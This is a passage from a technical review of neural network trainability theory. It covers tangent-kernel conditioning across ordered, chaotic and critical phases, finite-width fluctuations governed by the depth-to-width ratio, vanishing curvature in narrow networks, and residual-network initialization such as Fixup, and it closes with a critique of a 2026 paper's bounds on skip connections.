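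Pooling therefore slows training in the ordered phase and on the critical line. In the chaotic phase, it makes predictions on new inputs fade later, because the diagonal takes longer to dominate. The infinite-width test accuracies on CIFAR-10 showed both effects. In one band of the ordered phase, networks without pooling did much better, although practitioners usually expect pooling to help.

Xiao and colleagues calculated that one dropout layer before the output raises only the kernel's diagonal entries, so the condition number in the ordered phase levels off instead of growing exponentially. With 20 examples, 5% dropout and small random biases, it levels off at around 400. The calculation probably overstates the benefit because it treats the kernel as fixed, but dropout removes different units at every step, and the extra diagonal part depends on which units remain.

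### ReLU networks

For ReLU with He initialization, $1-c$ shrinks like $1/l^2$ and the multiplier is about $1-3/l$. The same substitution as before gives a slightly different limit, $\alpha=1/4$, so the condition number tends to $(n+3)/3$, or 7.7 for 20 examples.

Whether a very deep ReLU network's kernel is better conditioned than a linear network's depends on the data. *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) proves that, for two inputs separated by a small angle, a ReLU network's kernel has a lower condition number than a linear network's, and that depth lowers it further. For 20 inputs with a cosine of 0.99 between every pair, the linear network's condition number is 1,981, while the very deep ReLU network's approaches 7.7. But if the 20 inputs are perpendicular, the linear network's condition number is 1, the ideal value, and the very deep ReLU network's is higher.

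Theorists disagree slightly about how fast the kernel approaches its limit. St-Arnaud and colleagues give a rate of $1/L$ for ReLU. *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) gives $\log(L)/L$ for both ReLU and tanh on the critical line. The slower rate appears to be right, because the logarithm appears when the ReLU expansion is carried one term further.

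In a ReLU network without biases, changing the weight variance only multiplies the whole kernel by a constant, so it doesn't affect the condition number. With random biases, it can. In *Order and Chaos*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019) studied networks in which the biases contribute a share $\beta^2$ of the variance and the weights contribute the rest, which keeps the signal size constant. For ReLU, $\chi$ is then $1-\beta^2$, so these networks are in the ordered phase.

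Such a network can still be deep before this matters. Jacot and colleagues proved that the ReLU kernel approaches a constant matrix at a rate of at most $\chi^{L/2}$, compared with $L\chi^L$ for smooth functions. The rates differ because ReLU's multiplier depends on the angle between two inputs, which shrinks only as the square root of $1-c$. If the bias variance is 1 divided by the width, a common choice, then at width 1,000 $\chi^{L/2}$ takes about 2,000 layers to fall by a factor of $e$.

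Hayou and colleagues say the kernel approaches a constant matrix in both the ordered and chaotic phases, which would make it singular. For the chaotic phase, this conflicts with the result of Xiao and colleagues. The proof by Hayou and colleagues bounds only the entries for distinct inputs, so it does not cover the diagonal entries, which explode. Their conclusion that the kernel carries no information about new inputs still holds, but their claim that training is impossible does not.

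They also compared the infinite-width formula with ordinary SGD on MNIST. The formula used 10,000 images. The table gives test accuracy for fully connected networks, where "fails" means about 10%.

| Network | Kernel formula, critical | Kernel formula, ordered | SGD, critical | SGD, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3 layers | 96.6% | 96.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| ReLU, 30 layers | 97.0% | fails | 97.6% | fails |
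| tanh, 30 layers | 97.3% | fails | 97.9% | fails |
| ReLU, 300 layers | fails | fails | 98.1% | fails |
| tanh, 300 layers | fails | fails | 98.5% | fails |

The ordered networks were an extreme case, with $\sigma_w^2=0.01$ and therefore $\chi$ at most 0.01. After 30 layers, the differences between inputs were far too small for a computer's usual number format. These failures are weak evidence about mildly ordered networks.

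The critical networks with 300 layers are more informative, because SGD trained them well where the kernel formula failed. Hayou and colleagues conclude that the lazy regime cannot explain the performance of deep networks. The $1/L$ decay alone shouldn't reduce accuracy to chance, since shrinking all the outputs equally doesn't change which class has the highest output. Slightly unequal class sizes or rounding errors may explain the rest of the drop. Whatever the cause, the limit applies only if the kernel stays constant, and it didn't prevent SGD from training these networks.

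### Activation functions that improve conditioning with depth

Since the constant eigenvector causes the ill-conditioning on the critical line, one remedy is removing the constant part of the signal. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they push all inputs towards the same direction. Jacot and colleagues proposed subtracting the activation function's mean and rescaling it to give its output mean 0 and variance 1 for standard Gaussian inputs. They proved that any nonlinear function normalized this way gives $\chi>1$ when the biases are small enough, which moves the network into the chaotic phase.

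Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020), in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*, bound the resulting condition number for networks without biases. They measure nonlinearity by

$$\mu = 1-\left(\mathbb{E}[u\,\phi(u)]\right)^2,$$

which is 0 for a linear function and at most 1. Near zero correlation, each layer multiplies the correlation between two inputs by about $1-\mu$, so all pairs become perpendicular with depth. If no two inputs of length 1 have an inner product larger in size than $1-\delta$, the condition number approaches 1 exponentially once the depth exceeds an amount of order $\log(n/\delta)/\mu$. For wide enough networks of about this depth, gradient descent reaches error $\epsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$, however close together the inputs were.

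The strength of the nonlinearity also determines how much generalization suffers. For ordinary ReLU, centered and rescaled, $\chi$ is 1.47 and $\chi_*$ is 0.73. Their ratio is exactly ½, so the infinite-width theory predicts that outputs on new inputs shrink like $L/2^L$.

Agarwal and colleagues used NormReLU, a much gentler function that moves the kink to about −1.6. About 94% of Gaussian inputs then fall on its linear side, $\chi$ is only 1.04, and the predicted depth scale for generalization is about 18 layers. They trained fully connected networks with 32 and 64 layers of width 3,000 on CIFAR-10. NormReLU networks trained faster and reached higher test accuracy than ReLU networks with batch or layer normalization, although they needed step sizes of around $10^{-5}$.

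The theorem does not explain this success. With NormReLU's $\mu\approx0.016$ and 50,000 examples, the bound doesn't apply below about 2,900 layers. NormReLU may have worked because it is nearly linear and close to the critical line, rather than because it made the kernel nearly perfectly conditioned.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that, for an algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data, the number of averages needed to learn the function a deep random network computes grows exponentially with the network's depth. Both this difficulty and the good conditioning arise because a deep random network makes almost any two inputs perpendicular, which hides their similarity.

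Researchers have also chosen activation functions by computing the kernel directly. *Reproducing Activation Function for Deep Learning* (2021) compared activation functions in networks that solve differential equations, and found that the kernel had the lowest condition numbers at initialization with a trainable mixture of polynomial, sine and Gaussian terms.

### Width first, then depth

All these limits take the width to infinity at each fixed depth and then increase the depth. This order makes the kernel deterministic and keeps it constant during training. The formulas therefore apply to networks far wider than they are deep. If depth grows in proportion to width, the kernel of a plain network varies randomly between initializations, and no single value such as $(n+2)/2$ describes it. The link between the condition number and the speed of gradient descent on a fixed kernel follows from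 algebra and doesn't depend on the order of the limits.

St-Arnaud and colleagues keep width much larger than depth but let depth and training time vary with the size of the dataset. In a deep ReLU network, the kernel can distinguish a new input from others only if it lies within a small angle of a training example, and that angle shrinks roughly like $1/L$. A larger dataset leaves smaller gaps between examples, so the network can be deeper. They prove that predictions can still depend on the input if depth grows no faster than the inverse of the angle between neighboring training inputs. Stopping training early keeps the smallest eigenvalues from making the predictions unstable. The theorem does not show that the predictions are accurate.

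Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-induced NTK*, study the limit of infinite depth without requiring infinite width. Their network forms its output by adding up the activities of many regularly spaced layers. They prove that the smallest eigenvalue of a modified tangent kernel grows at least in proportion to the input dimension and that, under certain conditions, the kernel stays constant during training. The proofs assume that every layer shrinks differences between inputs. This would erase the signal in a plain network, but the direct connections to the output prevent that here, so the results don't carry over to plain networks.

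For residual networks, which have skip connections, the order in which width and depth go to infinity does not always matter. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) shows that if each block's contribution is multiplied by $1/\sqrt L$, the covariance of the activities at initialization has the same limit in either order. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to other scalings.

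*Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) studies such networks during training, with the weights and step sizes scaled so that the hidden activities keep changing even at infinite width and depth. It also tracks the correlations that arise because the forward and backward passes share the same weights. These correlations are left out of the derivation of $\chi$, and the paper finds that their role changes once training begins. The kernel does not stay constant in this limit, so its condition number at initialization no longer determines the speed of training.

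## Finite width and the depth-to-width ratio

The infinite-width formulas give the same gradient size and tangent kernel for every random initialization. In a finite-width network, both vary between initializations, and this variation grows with depth. The amount of variation depends mainly on the depth-to-width ratio $r=L/N$.

### A random factor from every layer

Suppose each layer multiplies the squared gradient by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the average squared gradient doesn't change with depth. But a typical run has about as many small factors as large ones, and each pair multiplies the squared gradient by 0.75. After 100 layers, a typical squared gradient is about $6\times10^{-7}$ times its starting value, while a few runs with enormous gradients keep the average unchanged.

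Wide layers do the same thing more mildly. Take a ReLU layer with Gaussian weights and He initialization, and apply its Jacobian to a vector of length 1. The new squared length is

$$\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N s_i\,u_i^2,$$

where the $u_i$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers and $s_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Each term $2s_iu_i^2$ has mean 1 and mean square $4\cdot\tfrac12\cdot3=6$, so its variance is 5. The layer's factor therefore has mean 1 and variance $5/N$. Its logarithm has a variance of about $5/N$ too, but a mean of about $-5/(2N)$, because the logarithm penalizes a decrease more than it rewards an equal increase.

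Over many layers the logarithms add up, so the logarithm of the squared length performs a random walk. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that after $L$ layers it is approximately Gaussian with

$$\text{mean } -\frac{\beta}{2},\qquad \text{variance } \beta=\frac{5L}{N}.$$

For a linear network, $\beta$ is $2L/N$. The proof doesn't use the common approximation that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass. Since the weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, replacing the on-off states of the ReLU units with independent coin flips doesn't change the distribution of the singular values.

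The mean of the squared length is still 1, but its median is $e^{-\beta/2}$:

| $L/N$ | Median squared gradient | Share of starts above the mean | Mean square divided by squared mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 46% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 36% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 13% | 148 |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 1.3% | $5\times10^8$ |

He initialization keeps the mean squared gradient constant, but this mean is a poor predictor of a single network's squared gradient once $L/N$ approaches 1. Caesar's 96-layer ReLU networks of width 64 had a ratio of 1.5. The formula gives them a median squared gradient of about 2% of the mean, which may partly explain why none of them reached 85% training accuracy.

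If the layers have different widths, $\beta$ is five times the sum of $1/N_l$ over the layers. One layer of width 10 then contributes as much variance as 100 layers of width 1,000.

Orthogonal weights remove the random walk in a linear network because they preserve every length exactly. Combette and colleagues show that orthogonal initialization also suppresses the leading fluctuations, of order $L/N$, for tanh and similar functions at their critical point. It helps ReLU less because the units still switch on and off at random. The same calculation with orthogonal weights gives a variance of $3/N$ per layer instead of $5/N$.

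### How much the kernel varies

At fixed depth, the kernel's fluctuations vanish as the width $N$ grows, and the corrections start at order $1/N$, as *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) explains. The fluctuations don't vanish when depth grows along with width.

A standard measure of how much a diagonal entry $K(x,x)$ varies between random initializations is its mean square divided by its squared mean. This ratio is 1 if the entry is the same for every initialization, and 2 if its standard deviation equals its mean. For a network with one output, $K(x,x)$ is the structure matrix of $x$. Adding layers of the same width makes this matrix less predictable, even though it raises $P$ and, by the parameter-count argument, a larger $P$ should make the matrix more predictable.

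Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that for ReLU networks with He initialization this ratio lies between two constant multiples of $e^{5L/N}$. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, found the exact limits when depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio $r$. They considered ReLU networks with one output and trainable biases that start at zero. In the chaotic phase, the limit is

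$$\frac{\mathbb E[K(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[K(x,x)]^2}\;\to\;\frac{e^{5r}}{2r}\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-4r}}{4r}\right).$$

This follows from the layer formula, in which the weights of layer $l$ contribute the squared activity entering the layer times the squared gradient arriving from above. Each contribution contains a random forward factor from every layer below and a random backward factor from every layer above. If two layers are $sN$ layers apart, their contributions share the same factors outside the gap, and each shared factor multiplies the average product of the two contributions by $1+5/N$. For each layer inside the gap, one contribution has the forward factor and the other has the backward factor. These two factors are only weakly correlated and multiply the average by $1+1/N$. The average product is therefore proportional to $e^{5r-4s}$, and averaging it over all pairs of layers gives the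 formula.

On the critical line, the contribution of the biases also matters, and the limit depends on the input:

| $L/N$ | Chaotic phase | Critical line, input of length 1, input dimension equal to width | Ordered phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 56 | 23 | 1 |

If the input's squared length is comparable to its dimension, as is common after normalizing images, the weights dominate and the critical value is the same as the chaotic one.

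In the chaotic phase, these limits show that the standard deviation is at least as large as the mean only when $L/N$ is above about 0.19. This corrects Hanin and Nica's statement that it is at least as large whenever $L/N$ is bounded away from zero.

In the ordered phase, the kernel is predictable only because most layers contribute almost nothing to it. The signal and the gradients both fade, so nearly all of $K(x,x)$ comes from the biases of roughly the top $1/(1-\chi)$ layers. Few random factors therefore affect the kernel, however deep the network is.

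Seleznova and Kutyniok checked the formulas by simulating networks of width 100, 200 and 500, with 500 random initializations per configuration. The measured ratios agreed well with the formulas once the networks were deep and wide enough. In the ordered phase the ratios were slightly above 1, most visibly near the critical line, where $1/(1-\chi)$ becomes comparable to the width and more layers contribute. If the layers widened towards the output, the ratio in the ordered phase could peak at some depth and then fall.

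The entries for pairs of different inputs behave similarly. Their mean is between 1/4 and 1 times the diagonal mean, and in simulations they varied only slightly more than the diagonal entries.

### How far the first step moves the kernel

The lazy regime requires a kernel that stays put during training as well as one that starts out predictable. Hanin and Nica calculated the average change in $K(x,x)$ after one SGD step on the example $x$ with squared error. On the critical line, for an input of length 1 and dimension $d_0$, the change relative to the mean of $K(x,x)$ is of order

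$$\eta\,\frac{L^2}{N d_0}\,e^{5L/N}.$$

At fixed depth this vanishes as the width grows, which agrees with the infinite-width theory. If depth, width and input dimension all grow in proportion, it doesn't vanish, so the kernel can adapt to the data. Hanin and Nica conjecture that there is a middle range, with large depth and width but small $L/N$, where networks are stable enough to train and still learn features from the data.

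Seleznova and Kutyniok extended the calculation to the other two phases. With a constant learning rate, the relative change tends to infinity in the chaotic phase and to zero in the ordered phase. They conclude that deep networks can follow the fixed-kernel theory only in the ordered phase.

The relative change becomes infinite only if the learning rate stays constant. In the chaotic phase it grows like $\eta\chi^L$, but the kernel's largest eigenvalue also grows like $\chi^L$, so a stable $\eta$ must shrink like $\chi^{-L}$, which cancels the growth. The first-step theorem therefore doesn't show that a chaotic network trained with a stable learning rate leaves the lazy regime immediately.

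The zero change in the ordered phase doesn't carry over to a full training run either. In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained tanh networks with a step size of $1/\lambda_{\max}(K)$, measured separately for each initialization. They measured the angle between the initial and final kernels, which ignores changes in overall size. In all three phases, this angle was generally larger at larger depth-to-width ratios. In ordered convolutional networks with 256 channels, it grew tenfold with depth, while the variation between initializations hardly changed. Slow training may account for part of this growth, since deep ordered networks need more steps and so have more time to change.

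### Vanishing curvature in narrow networks

Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues (2021), in *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods*, studied what happens when width grows more slowly than depth. They began with a linear network of width 1, the chain of single weights that Sun also uses. With weights drawn uniformly between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, which is Xavier's rule for this width, the mean squared output stays constant, but the typical output shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt3/e\approx0.64$ per layer, to about $10^{-6}$ after 30 layers. Widening the range to $\pm e$ stabilizes the typical size but makes the mean square grow 2.5-fold per layer, and no choice of variance stabilizes both.

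Small gradients need not slow training if the loss is correspondingly flat, because a flat loss permits larger steps. Orvieto and colleagues therefore also examined the second derivatives. In the chain, second derivatives with respect to two different weights shrink at the same exponential rate as the gradient, and those with respect to a single weight shrink twice as fast. The Hessian's diagonal entries are therefore close to zero, and its eigenvalues nearly add up to zero. Some eigenvalues must then be positive and some negative, and all are tiny, so training starts on a plateau around a very flat saddle point.

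A larger fixed step size doesn't solve this, because the plateau doesn't last. Take a chain of 30 weights, one example with input and target 1, and start every weight at 0.5. The solution has every weight at 1. There, the largest curvature is 30, so the step size must stay below $2/30$. At the start, each weight's gradient is about $0.5^{29}$. Orvieto and colleagues' bound for gradient flow puts the time to reach the solution at no less than

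$$\frac{0.5^{-28}-1}{28}\approx 9.6\text{ million},$$

or more than 140 million steps of size $2/30$. While the gradient is growing, RMSProp's running estimate of its size lags behind, so the rescaled gradient stays at 1 or above. RMSProp therefore crosses the plateau at a speed that doesn't depend on depth, and slows down in effect when the gradients become large.

Orvieto and colleagues proved that a width proportional to depth is enough to keep the median squared signal close to its mean. For a linear Gaussian network, their argument guarantees a median within 50% of the mean if the width is at least about nine times the depth. The log-normal formula gives a median of $e^{-L/N}$ times the mean, so a width of 1.4 times the depth is enough.

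They had no theorem for networks between these two cases, so they ran experiments. In ReLU networks on Fashion-MNIST, gradients and curvature vanished with depth when the width was $\sqrt L$, but stayed stable in wider networks. They then trained a network with 128 layers of width 32, a depth-to-width ratio of 4, from He initialization with ten random seeds. SGD had trouble leaving the plateau, while RMSProp trained it successfully. At this ratio, the random walk predicts a median squared gradient of 0.00005.

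The pattern was the same in a 500-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, made by removing the skip connections and batch normalization from a ResNet. RMSProp trained it without a learning-rate schedule. Extra channels or larger filters did not prevent the vanishing in such networks. Part of the cause was padding the image borders with zeros, which removes signal at every layer when images are small. Padding that wraps around to the opposite edge slowed the loss of signal.

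This success is consistent with the earlier experiments in which adaptive optimizers didn't help. Those networks were probably hard to train because they lost the differences between inputs or had a badly conditioned Jacobian. Narrow critical networks are hard to train at least partly because their gradients are too small overall, which RMSProp can correct.

### Is the chaotic phase still trainable?

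Xiao and colleagues' infinite-width theory predicts that very deep chaotic networks are easy to train, because their kernel approaches a multiple of the identity matrix. Finite width weakens this argument in two ways.

At finite width, the kernel's diagonal entries may no longer be equal. If the random initialization multiplied the whole kernel by one factor, only the step size would have to change. But if the factor differs between examples, the conditioning worsens, because the condition number is at least the largest diagonal entry divided by the smallest. As a rough estimate, if the diagonal entries are log-normal and independent across 1,000 examples, a ratio of mean square to squared mean of 1.45 implies a condition number of at least about 50, compared with 1 in the infinite-width limit. A ratio of 56 implies one in the hundreds of thousands. Independence is a guess. It is plausible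 in the chaotic phase, where different inputs become nearly unrelated, but the random-walk theorem covers only one vector at a time.

Second, the kernel changes during training. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, measured how much the kernel varied in tanh and ReLU networks with widths from 50 to 500. For both activations, the kernels of deep chaotic networks varied widely between initializations and changed substantially during training. Deep ordered networks stayed close to the fixed-kernel theory but quickly became untrainable as depth increased.

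The tanh measurements matter because the exact ReLU formulas don't test the claim. In a ReLU network whose biases start at zero, raising the weight variance makes gradients explode without making different inputs unrelated. The kernel's off-diagonal entries still have a mean of at least a quarter of the diagonal, so even the average kernel does not approach a multiple of the identity matrix.

The best direct test suggests that chaotic networks do train. Matveev and colleagues trained convolutional and fully connected tanh networks with 2 to 32 layers to tell airplanes from frogs, using 2,048 CIFAR-10 images and full-batch gradient descent. All the critical and chaotic networks reached a tenth of their starting error within 100,000 steps, while the deepest ordered networks did not train at all. As predicted, generalization suffered in the fully connected chaotic networks, whose test accuracy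 fell to chance as the depth-to-width ratio grew. Convolutional networks with global average pooling kept a test accuracy near 90%, except at the largest ratios in the chaotic phase.

The test covered fully connected networks only up to $L/N$ of about 0.22, because their widths were at least 144. The target also left a tenth of the error unfitted, which could hide slow directions. Setting the step size from each network's own kernel also removes the most obvious danger of random variation. With a step size calculated from the average kernel, an initialization with an unusually large kernel would diverge and a typical one would learn slowly.

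The prediction of trainability seems to hold at moderate depth-to-width ratios if the step size suits the actual network. At ratios near 1, the infinite-width argument no longer supports the prediction.

### Which networks are wide enough?

The threshold depends on the architecture. For convolutional networks, the natural measure of width is the number of channels $C$, or $C$ times the number of positions in a filter. In measurements by Matveev and colleagues, the kernel's variation at critical initialization was approximately a function of $L/C$ alone. In the chaotic phase, the variation also depended on $C$ itself and grew more slowly than in fully connected networks.

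Recurrent networks depart from infinite-width behavior much sooner than feedforward networks, because they apply the same matrix at every step and repeatedly amplify its strongest directions. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026) derives the exact average signal size for linear recurrent networks with complex Gaussian weights, and gradients follow the same law. The infinite-width prediction fails once the number of steps is comparable to $\sqrt N$, rather than $N$. At width 1,024, where $\sqrt N$ is 32, the formula gives an average squared signal of about 10 times its starting value after 96 steps and about 160 times after 128. In a feedforward linear network with independent layers, the average would stay exactly at its starting value.

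Large feedforward networks used in practice are usually far wider than they are deep, as Hanin and Nica noted for convolutional networks in 2019. Among language models, GPT-3 (2020) has 96 blocks of width 12,288, and Llama 3.1 405B (2024) has 126 blocks of width 16,384. Both have a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.008 if each block counts as one layer, and about 0.03 if it counts as four. At 0.008, the squared gradient of a plain ReLU network would typically vary by about 20% between initializations. These models also have skip connections and normalization, so the formula for plain networks is only a rough guide to them.

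Many trainability experiments used much larger depth-to-width ratios: 0.5 for the 200-layer networks of Pennington and colleagues, 1.5 for Caesar's deepest networks and 4 for the 128-layer network of Orvieto and colleagues. Training failures in these experiments can come partly from the networks being narrow relative to their depth, which large practical networks are not.

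## Skip connections, normalization and attention

Most large practical networks have skip connections and normalization, and language models also have attention. Each of these changes how signals and gradients behave with depth, and therefore which random initializations the network can be trained from.

A residual network is a chain of blocks. Each block computes a small branch $F_l$, usually one to three layers, and adds the result to its own input:

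$$z^l = z^{l-1} + s\,F_l(z^{l-1}).$$

The multiplier $s$ is 1 in the standard design, and $L$ now counts blocks. If $B_l$ is the Jacobian of branch $l$, the input-output Jacobian is

$$R = (I + sB_L)\cdots(I + sB_1).$$

Each factor is the identity matrix plus a perturbation, and $s$ controls the size of the perturbation.

### How large the branches may be

Let $v$ be the gradient arriving at a block from above. Passing it back through the block gives a squared length of

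$$\|(I+sB)^\top v\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + 2s\,v^\top B v + s^2\|B^\top v\|^2.$$

The weights are random with mean zero, so the middle term averages to zero. If $\chi$ is the branch's gradient factor, the last term averages $s^2\chi\|v\|^2$. On average, one block therefore multiplies the squared gradient by $1+s^2\chi$, which is never below 1, so gradients in a residual network can explode but cannot vanish.

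| ReLU network with He initialization | Factor per block | Squared gradient after 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 1 | 1 |
| Skip connections, $s=1$ | 2 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ |
| Skip connections, $s=1/\sqrt L$ | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| Skip connections, $s=1/L$ | 1.0001 | 1.01 |

With $s=1/\sqrt L$, the product is $(1+\chi/L)^L$, which approaches $e^\chi$ as $L$ grows and so stays bounded at any depth. The weight variance then matters much less than in a plain network. Raising the variance 10% above He's value makes the squared gradient grow about 14,000-fold over 100 plain layers, but only threefold over 100 scaled blocks.

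The forward signal has the same problem when $s=1$. Ling, He and Qiu (2018), in *Spectrum concentration in deep residual learning*, give a recursion for its size in which every term is positive, so the signal keeps growing with depth. ReLU makes it grow faster because branches that end in a ReLU have no negative outputs and all push the signal in a similar direction. Under the recursion with He initialization, the squared signal grows about 2.9-fold per block.

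Ling and colleagues also computed the singular values of $R$ for residual networks of width 400 with up to ten blocks and He initialization. Most were close to zero, with a long tail of extremely large values. They argue that the weight variance must shrink like $1/L$, which has the same effect on $\chi$ as $s=1/\sqrt L$. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks initialized this way learned orders of magnitude faster.

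Scaled branches also preserve the differences between inputs. Suppose each branch has a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer, with He's variance and $s=1/\sqrt L$. In the infinite-width recursion, two perpendicular inputs end up about 75° apart, however many blocks there are. The angle falls to about 9° after 100 blocks with $s=1$, and to 5° after 100 layers of a plain network.

### Near-isometry with any activation function

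Plain ReLU networks with unstructured random weights cannot reach dynamical isometry. Residual networks can, as Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way*. When each branch is small, of order $1/\sqrt L$, only the variance of its Jacobian matters in the limit of many blocks. The finer details of the activation function drop out, much as the shape of individual steps drops out of a long random walk. The S-transform of the whole network becomes

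$$S_R(t)=e^{-\gamma(1+2t)},$$

where $\gamma$ is $s^2\chi$ added up over the blocks. The squared singular values then have mean $e^\gamma$ and a variance of $2\gamma$ relative to the squared mean. For comparison, this relative variance is 400 in a plain Gaussian ReLU network with 200 layers. Tarnowski and colleagues also give the edges of the distribution:

| $\gamma$ | Mean squared singular value | Smallest singular value | Largest singular value |
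|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.125 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.027 | 36 |

Dividing He's variance by $L$ gives $\gamma=1$, which is some way from isometry. But unlike in a plain network, the spread stays the same as blocks are added, and a smaller variance can make it arbitrarily small.

They tested the formula on CIFAR-10 with networks of 10 and 20 blocks and several activation functions, including ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid (an S-shaped function from 0 to 1). They chose each network's weight variance to give $\gamma=0.125$. The measured spectra were nearly the same for every activation function and both depths. Most of the training curves were also similar, more so than when all networks had the same weight variance.

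The sigmoid network learned much more slowly, although it started with the same spectrum. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so the network needs at least eight times ReLU's weight variance to reach the same $\gamma$. The sigmoid's outputs are also always positive and accumulate from block to block. The researchers attribute the slow learning to the resulting growth of the signal, which pushes the sigmoid into its flat range. They conclude that the initial spectrum doesn't fully determine training performance.

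### Branches that start at zero

Setting $\gamma=0$ gives perfect isometry. The usual way is to set the last layer of every branch to zero, so the network begins as the identity map between its first and last layers. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma used this idea in 2019 in an initialization called Fixup to train standard residual networks without batch normalization.

A residual branch can output zero at initialization and still train, unlike a plain network whose weights are all zero. If each of the branch's $m$ layers is a single number, the branch computes $a_m\cdots a_1z$. When only $a_m$ starts at zero, the derivative with respect to $a_m$ is $a_{m-1}\cdots a_1z$, which isn't zero. The derivatives with respect to the other weights contain the factor $a_m=0$, so only the last layer changes in the first step. The others can start changing in the second.

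The remaining question is how large the other $m-1$ weights should be. Give each of them the size $u$. For an input of size 1, the first gradient step changes the branch's output by an amount proportional to $\eta u^{2(m-1)}$. All $L$ branches do this at once, and their changes can add up. To keep the total change independent of depth, each branch must contribute a share of $1/L$, which requires

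$$u = L^{-1/(2m-2)}.$$

Fixup scales down the initial weights of the inner layers in each branch. With 100 branches of two layers each, the weights in the first layer of each branch start at a tenth of their usual size.

Under the same rule, the squared activity entering the last layer of a branch is $1/L$ of its usual value. That squared activity is the layer's contribution to the structure matrix, so adding up $L$ such contributions gives eigenvalues that don't grow with depth, unlike those of an isometric plain network.

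### Does the structure matrix explain skip connections?

In the August 2026 paper, Qi offers a different explanation, in which skip connections help because they keep the eigenvalues of the structure matrix from decaying with depth. The support for this is Proposition 18. Let $\delta<1$ be an upper limit on the largest singular value of every block's Jacobian without its skip connection, and let $\nu$ limit how strongly a block's output responds to its own parameters. For $L$ blocks, the proposition says

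$$\lambda_{\max}(A_{\text{plain}})\le\frac{\nu^2}{1-\delta^2},\qquad \lambda_{\max}(A_{\text{skip}})\le\frac{\nu^2(1+\delta)^{2L}}{(1+\delta)^2-1}.$$

The first bound is constant in depth and the second grows exponentially. Both are correct, but they are upper bounds, so they don't show that either eigenvalue is larger. For example, in a chain of 50 blocks that each multiply a single number by a weight of $-\tfrac12$, adding a skip connection to every block changes each factor from $-\tfrac12$ to $+\tfrac12$. With an input of 1, both structure matrices equal $50/4^{49}$, or about $10^{-28}$, but the bounds are 1.3 for the plain chain and about $3\times10^{17}$ for the one with skips.

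The bound is also very loose for random weights. In a wide network with one ReLU layer per branch and $\delta=0.1$, the bound's factor $(1+\delta)^{2L}$ reaches 190 million after 100 blocks, while the formula of Tarnowski and colleagues gives about 3.3 for the largest squared singular value of $R$.

The condition $\delta<1$ is also a problem. It requires each layer to shrink every direction, which Qi says standard initialization ensures. But He initialization keeps the mean squared singular value at 1, so the largest singular value can't be below 1. For a wide, square ReLU layer, the largest is about 2.4 with He initialization and about 1.7 with Xavier's variance. PyTorch's default variance only just satisfies the condition, at 0.99.

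The proposition also does not cover $\lambda_{\min}$, the eigenvalue used in the upper bound on the loss, so Qi relies on an experiment for it.

### The depth and width experiment

Qi built four small networks from repeated modules, two without skip connections and two that add skips to the same designs. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Qi computed the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the structure matrix at initialization in two sweeps:

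| Sweep | Held fixed | Networks without skips | Networks with skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth multiplier from 1 to 100 | width multiplier 64 | both eigenvalues decay rapidly | logarithms of both grow linearly |
| Width multiplier from 16 to 1,600 | depth multiplier 1 | both rise unevenly, then level off and approach each other | same |

The two eigenvalues moved closer together on a log scale as either multiplier increased. Qi presents these results as curves and descriptions and does not list the eigenvalues.

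The identity-plus-branch product predicts the growth with skips when branches have a fixed size. With PyTorch's default variance and one ReLU layer per branch, each block multiplies the squared gradient by 7/6, which compounds to a factor of five million over 100 blocks. The leveling off with width may partly reflect the logarithmic scale. In a fully connected network with ordinary weights, the eigenvalues grow roughly in proportion to width, and half of the total rise in the logarithm of width occurs between widths of 16 and 160.

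The rapid decay without skip connections is compatible with the lower bound of 1 that an output bias places on the eigenvalues, if the eigenvalues start well above 1 and fall towards it. They did approach 1 in the 2025 experiments by Qi and colleagues.

The narrowing gap also suggests that the eigenvalues have a lower bound, since an output bias adds the same amount to each of them. In a ReLU network without biases, every layer's average contribution would shrink by the same factor, so the ratio of the eigenvalues would not be expected to improve. If the eigenvalues did fall far below 1, the networks must have lacked an output bias or ended in something other than a trainable linear layer.

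Proposition 18's bound for plain networks is constant in depth, so it doesn't predict a decay to zero either. The bound stays constant because of the last block's own parameters, which also produce the floor.

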